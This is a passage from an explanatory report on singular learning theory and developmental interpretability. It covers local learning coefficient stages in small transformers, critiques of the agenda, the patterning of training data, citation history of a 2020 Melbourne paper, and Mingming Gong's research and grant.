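Retraining from other random starting points gave similar stages. A second experiment used a 50,000-parameter transformer that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. The LLC curve also divided its training into five stages, four of which had identifiable changes. Standard measures of curvature did not show the same clear boundaries in this experiment.

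The changes overlap the stage boundaries more than the table suggests. The heads of the induction circuit begin to work together in the second stage, and the previous-token heads keep strengthening through the fourth. Hoogland and colleagues also chose their behavioural measures knowing that models of this kind form induction circuits, so the match is less impressive than a blind prediction would have been. They say a causal link between changes in the LLC and changes in structure has yet to be shown.

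The LLC also fell in some stages, including the language model's third stage. In the standard account, as in the example with regions A and B, λ rises while the loss falls. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full explanation an open problem. In the smaller transformer, many weights shrank to zero as the LLC fell, which probably explains part of the decrease. They had no comparable explanation for the language model.

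### SGD is not Bayesian inference

These experiments used training time in place of sample size, a substitution that no theorem justifies. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of alignment, made this a central point in a review of *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. Kosoy considered the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment, but thought that SLT did not explain how ideal Bayesian inference, which is computationally intractable, relates to SGD or some other practical algorithm, or what distinguishes neural networks from arbitrary singular models. Kosoy also doubted that phase transitions should be the central object, because safety depends on how models generalise, whether or not they learn in jumps.

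Murfet addressed the SGD problem in the interview with Filan, though not in reply to Kosoy. The LLC describes how perturbing the weights changes the loss, which is meaningful whether or not SGD resembles Bayesian inference. Murfet expected the missing proof to seem "a little bit academic" if changes in the LLC kept matching changes in structure.

That defends the LLC as a measurement tool, but it gives up much of the theory's appeal. Without a link to SGD, the free energy formula cannot predict which solution training will reach or when it will switch to another. Murfet thought the link most plausible where training could take either of two similar next steps, one simpler and one more accurate, and much harder to establish for solutions that lie far apart.

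A network that groks first memorises its training data and only much later, with no new data, begins to generalise. Since the number of training examples, n, never changes, a transition driven by growing n cannot explain the delay. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) therefore use SLT only to ask which solution the posterior favours, and leave the timing to the dynamics of SGD. They trained small networks on addition modulo 53. Averaged over 100 runs, the LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen data improved, although they estimated it from training data alone. A simple measure of total curvature followed almost the same path until the network had finished generalising, so the LLC added little information during the transition.

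Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for λ, but these do not support their claim that the generalising solution is simpler. For the network in this experiment, which has 1,024 hidden units, the formulas give at most about 27,000 for memorising and about 81,000 for a typical generalising solution. These values are not directly comparable, because the memorising formula holds the first layer fixed and counts only the output weights. The generalising value would also be lower than the memorising one if the trained network effectively used less than about a third of its hidden units. The measured fall in the LLC is better evidence for their account than the formulas are.

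### Four ways the agenda could fail

Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden listed four ways the agenda could fail, one of which is that transitions might be too infrequent, with most structure forming gradually. The evidence so far makes this a serious possibility for transitions that involve the whole model. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the last stage of the small language model, which takes up about two-thirds of training. Murfet told Filan that global transitions are probably rare in large models, because these learn many unrelated things at once. A model that is steadily memorising the names of US presidents will show no plateau in its loss, even if some other ability is forming suddenly. Murfet hypothesises that most transitions are confined to some of the weights and some of the data.

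Looking for such local transitions makes the opposite failure more likely, that of having too many to sort through. Each component and each kind of data has its own LLC curve, and the model-wide trend that Ji and colleagues found in Pythia-1B shows how hard it is to pick out the informative ones. No one knows how many separate transitions a large model goes through.

Transitions might also be so large that researchers would have to reinterpret the whole network each time. Hoogland described some contrary evidence to Filan in *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024). In small two-layer transformers, attention heads with different functions have distinct LLC curves. When the team measured the LLC on computer code, the curves of two induction heads separated, and one head turned out to specialise in syntax and punctuation. But even in such a small model, changes are not fully localised.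 Wang and Murfet report in *Patterning* (2026) that when the induction circuit forms and promotes a continuation, other heads counteract it, so the change affects the balance of the whole network.

The remaining worry is that structures are too isolated to add up to an understanding of the final model. In one case, Hoogland's team could follow structures as they combined. Heads in both layers first memorise short phrases. The first layer then seems to lose some of this information while the second is still gaining it, and heads in the two layers begin to work together to close nested brackets and quotation marks in the right order. The team noticed the shift in LLC measurements, then disabled connections between heads to confirm that they were working together. Even so, Hoogland said that the team did not fully understand this tiny model. The agenda's goal of a quantitative account of a whole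 trained network is much further off.

### From detecting stages to choosing data

Since 2024 the emphasis has shifted from finding transitions to asking which training data produces which structures. Murfet gave Filan a safety reason for asking this. Developers align models largely by training them on chosen examples and human feedback. But patterns that explain much of the world, such as arithmetic or planning, may become more deeply embedded than the behaviour this training adds. If conditions change after training, the model might keep its abilities but lose its good behaviour. Preventing this would require knowing how patterns in the data become structures in the model and which of those structures are fragile.

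By November 2024 Hoogland was describing developmental interpretability as one part of a wider programme that also studies how the geometry around a finished model changes with the data used to evaluate it. *Timaeus in 2024*, the organisation's annual review, announced a broader range of research and a focus on techniques that could affect the safety of frontier models in the near term. In January 2026 *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, by Elliott and colleagues, extended the study of stages to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. It replaces the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward.

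The main new tool is the susceptibility, which Wang and Murfet take from a 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues. It measures how a small change in the data would change the posterior around one component. To estimate it for an attention head, researchers sample weights near the trained ones, varying only that head, and record the loss on a particular token. If moving the head away from its trained weights raises this loss faster than the average loss, counting the token more heavily in training would keep the head closer to those weights.

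Wang and Murfet collect these values in a matrix χ, which relates a small change in the data, dh, to the structural change it produces, dμ = χ dh. They then choose the structural change they want and use the pseudoinverse of χ to find the smallest change in the data that should produce it. They call this patterning.

They first tried it on the architecture from the 2024 experiment. One pattern in the susceptibilities linked repeated phrases to the induction circuit, so they varied the weight of the corresponding tokens in the training loss and trained four models at each setting. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost never formed. Doubling or quadrupling the weight made them form earlier and more strongly, and the models with quadrupled weight often had three induction heads instead of one or two. Anyone who knew how the circuit worked could have guessed that repeated phrases would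 encourage it, so the experiment mainly shows that susceptibilities identify the right tokens.

A harder test used transformers that judge whether a string of brackets is valid. Wang and Murfet built on an earlier experiment whose training data fits two rules equally well. One rule requires correct nesting, while the other requires only equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Strings that satisfy only the second rule, such as ")(", appear only in the test data. Models trained on the original data averaged 31% accuracy on these strings when scored by the nesting rule.

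Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other, then added similar examples and trained 100 new models on each modified dataset. Strings that were nearly nested raised the LLC of the nesting solution, as intended, and all 100 models learned to count instead, with an average accuracy of 0.4%. Strings with nearly equal numbers of brackets raised the average accuracy to 49.7%. Wang and Murfet had meant these strings to make the counting solution more complex, but the LLC fell for both solutions, and fell further for nesting.

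In both cases training shifted towards the solution whose relative LLC had fallen, as expected if SGD favours what the posterior favours. Wang and Murfet treat this as further evidence that it does, though they still call this a hypothesis. They reached the second result by an unplanned route, which shows that they could not yet reliably predict how a change in the data would alter the LLC, even in a small model with two known solutions. They suggest that their changes may have been too large for a method that assumes infinitesimal ones. They also made every change at the start of training, and leave adjusting the data during training, as new structures appear, for future work. That would be closer to the agenda's original aim of intervening when a dangerous capability begins to form.

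## Who cited the paper, and how far Gong's involvement went

Researchers who took up SLT after 2020 cited the Melbourne paper mainly as a reason to use the theory or as an introduction to it. For definitions and theorems, they usually cited Watanabe directly. The main exception is a condition, named in the Melbourne paper, under which one can find λ by counting directions.

### What later papers took from it

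When Lau and colleagues introduced the local learning coefficient (LLC), they cited the journal version of the 2020 paper three times. They wrote that it had "forcefully argued" that singularities cause the gap in our understanding of model complexity, and gave this as their reason for turning to SLT. They also recommended it as further reading on what SLT implies for deep learning. They cited it again in an appendix, for SLT's potential to explain important phenomena in deep learning.

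None of these citations is for a method or a result. Lau and colleagues took the distinction between regular and singular models, and the law for how volume shrinks around a minimum, from Watanabe's 2009 textbook. They credit his 2001 paper with the original learning coefficient and his 2013 paper with the criterion behind their estimator.

The 2020 paper came closer to the LLC than these credits suggest. Murfet and colleagues took a small ball around one true parameter and defined λ by the rate at which the volume of nearly correct parameters inside the ball shrinks, also citing Watanabe's textbook. The LLC extends this definition to any local minimum of the loss.

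Both papers also correct a 1997 proposal by Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber to measure a network's complexity by the size of the low-loss region around a minimum. Murfet and colleagues divided that region's volume by t^(d/2), the factor expected in a regular model with d parameters and loss tolerance t, and took the negative logarithm. The result depends only on curvature in a regular model, but it also depends on t in a singular one, so it isn't a fixed measure of complexity. For example, if a model has ten parameters but the loss curves in only eight directions, dividing t by ten lowers the result by about 2.3. Lau and colleagues instead measured complexity by the exponent that describes how the volume scales with t.

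Chen and colleagues, who studied polygons in a toy model, trace the LLC from a passage in Watanabe's textbook directly to Lau and colleagues. They cite the 2020 paper for two other things. One is its criticism of a 2018 paper by Yao Zhang and colleagues, which described SGD as a competition between energy (the loss) and entropy (the volume of good solutions). That description resembles SLT's trade-off between loss and λ, but Chen and colleagues object that it misapplied the Laplace approximation. The 2020 paper had made the same objection and added that Zhang's team acknowledged the problem.

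Chen and colleagues also cite the 2020 paper as background on what it calls minimal singularity, where K is a sum of fewer squares than there are parameters. In this case, λ is half the number of squares. Chen and colleagues used this rule to find their exact values of λ for the pentagon and the hexagon.

This is the closest either paper comes to borrowing a technique from the 2020 paper. The rule follows easily from Watanabe's theorem on volumes, so the 2020 paper mainly supplied a name and a short explanation.

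Murfet and colleagues illustrated the rule with a linear model made of two matrices, but they did not state that the proof works only if the product of the matrices has full rank. For two 10×10 matrices, the rule gives a λ of 50, which is correct when the product is invertible but too high when it is zero.

Many alignment researchers learned about SLT from sources other than the 2020 paper. Jesse Hoogland wrote an early introduction for them, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, as part of the winter 2022 cohort of a training programme. It covers much of the same material as the 2020 paper, including the failure of the Laplace approximation and the argument that low-loss regions are valleys rather than basins. Its five references include Watanabe's textbook, Liam Carroll's thesis on phase transitions and an online seminar series called Metauni, but not the 2020 paper.

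Hoogland describes the post as "deeply indebted" to the thesis and the seminars, thanks Murfet and Lau for feedback, and closes with a passage from Murfet. Murfet clearly influenced the post, but it seems that this came more through teaching and conversation than through the paper. The post's references also fit Hoogland's main interest, which was how symmetries change during learning and produce phase transitions. Carroll had studied this, but the 2020 paper had not.

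### Who carried the work on

Only two of the six people who wrote the 2020 paper, Murfet and Wei, appear as authors of the main works that followed.

| Year | Work | From the 2020 team | New authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *Towards Developmental Interpretability* | Murfet | Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, van Wingerden |
| 2023 | Lau and colleagues on the LLC | Murfet, Wei | Lau, Furman, Wang |
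| 2023 | Chen and colleagues on the toy model | Murfet, Wei | Chen, Lau, Mendel |
| 2024 | Hoogland and colleagues on stages in language models | Murfet, Wei | Hoogland, Wang, Farrugia-Roberts, Carroll |
| 2026 | Wang and Murfet on patterning | Murfet | Wang |

Mingming Gong, Hui Li, Jesse Gell-Redman and Thomas Quella do not appear on any of these author lists. The people who continued the research were Murfet, Wei, younger Melbourne researchers such as Lau and Carroll, and others who came to SLT from AI safety.

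Murfet became the most closely identified with the safety agenda. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Embryology of AI* introduced Murfet and Hoogland as founders of Timaeus, although Murfet was not an author of the organisation's launch post. Wei had moved to Monash University's econometrics and business statistics department by the time of the revised LLC paper.

### Gong's own research

Gong works mainly on causal learning, the attempt to infer from data which variables influence others. Gong's home page, whose latest news dates from January 2024, also lists generative models, transfer learning and work with images, video and 3D data. Gong spent part of 2013 as an intern in Bernhard Schölkopf's laboratory at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, earned a PhD at the University of Technology Sydney, and held a postdoctoral post at Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon before joining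 Melbourne. The university's current profile, *A/Prof Mingming Gong*, lists Gong as an associate professor in statistics with 215 scholarly works.

Gong co-founded and co-directs two groups at Melbourne, the Causal Learning & Reasoning Group and the Melbourne Deep Learning Group. Gong may have come across SLT through the second group, but the home page lists no other director for it and does not describe its projects. SLT is not among Gong's stated interests.

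Gong's publication record is consistent with this. ML Anthology's *Gong, Mingming* lists 128 papers from 2015 to 2026, none with SLT in its title. Common subjects include causal discovery, learning from wrongly labelled data, image generation and estimating depth from photographs. Wei is the only other member of the 2020 team listed there as a co-author.

That list leaves out IEEE journals, and so the 2020 paper itself. The broader dblp bibliography, *Mingming Gong*, includes them. Among the journal and conference papers it lists from 2023 to mid-2025, the only title on SLT is the journal version of the 2020 paper. Gong could have used some of the theory in papers whose titles don't mention it, but a sustained research programme on SLT would be hard to miss in lists of this length.

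Gong's talks show no such programme either. Gong's *Academic Talks* lists 43 talks between 2016 and June 2025, none of them on SLT. Ten were in the last three months of 2020, around the time the paper appeared. Nine of those were about causality or domain adaptation (making a model trained on one kind of data work on another), and the tenth was a tutorial on depth estimation.

The closest connection between Gong's field and SLT is identifiability, the condition that different parameters always give different distributions. Gong has given talks and co-written papers on when causal structure is identifiable, for example in systems described by differential equations. SLT is largely about models that fail this condition. The two subjects therefore share a basic question, but it would be a guess to say that this drew Gong to the 2020 project.

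Gong and Wei continued to work together, but in Gong's field. Aoqi Zuo was the first author of two papers with them, *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) and *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024). A causal graph is a diagram showing which variables influence others. Researchers can use one to ask whether changing a protected attribute, such as sex, would change a model's prediction. Both papers deal with cases where only part of the graph is known, and neither is about SLT.

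### The grant

In the journal version, Murfet and colleagues acknowledge Australian Research Council grants to two of the six authors, Wei (DE200101253) and Gong (DE210101624). The version posted in 2020 has no acknowledgements.

Gong's grant is almost certainly the early-career award for the project "Causal Discovery from Unstructured Data", which the University of Melbourne announced in *DECRA funding awarded to MCDS Investigator*. The government's public record uses a different numbering system, so the match is based on the scheme, the year and the holder. According to that record, the Australian Research Council's *Causal Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2020), the award was worth A$410,775 and was meant to enable machines to discover causal relations in material such as images, text and sensor data.

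The acknowledged grant cannot have paid for the original work, because the council approved it on 1 December 2020, more than five weeks after the date on the paper, and its term began in February 2021. It could have supported Gong during the revision for the journal, which accepted the paper in April 2022. Researchers routinely acknowledge a personal fellowship on everything they publish while they hold it, so the acknowledgement does not mean SLT was part of the causal discovery project.

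### AI safety and Gong's share of the paper

Gong has also co-written several papers on adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs altered to fool a model, and *Safety at Scale*, a 2025 survey of the safety of large models with 44 authors. Co-writing a paper with so many others is weak evidence of anyone's personal views. Gong's home page and list of talks contain no statement on AI safety and nothing that links Gong to Timaeus or developmental interpretability.

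Gong's contribution to the 2020 paper is undocumented. The posted version has no statement of who did what, only a footnote about equal contribution. The journal version swaps the first two names, which suggests that Murfet and Wei led the work together. The code for the experiments is in Wei's GitHub account. Gong is third in both versions. The names are not in alphabetical order, which is usual in pure mathematics, so Gong's position may reflect the size of the contribution, but it does not connect Gong with any particular proof, experiment or passage.
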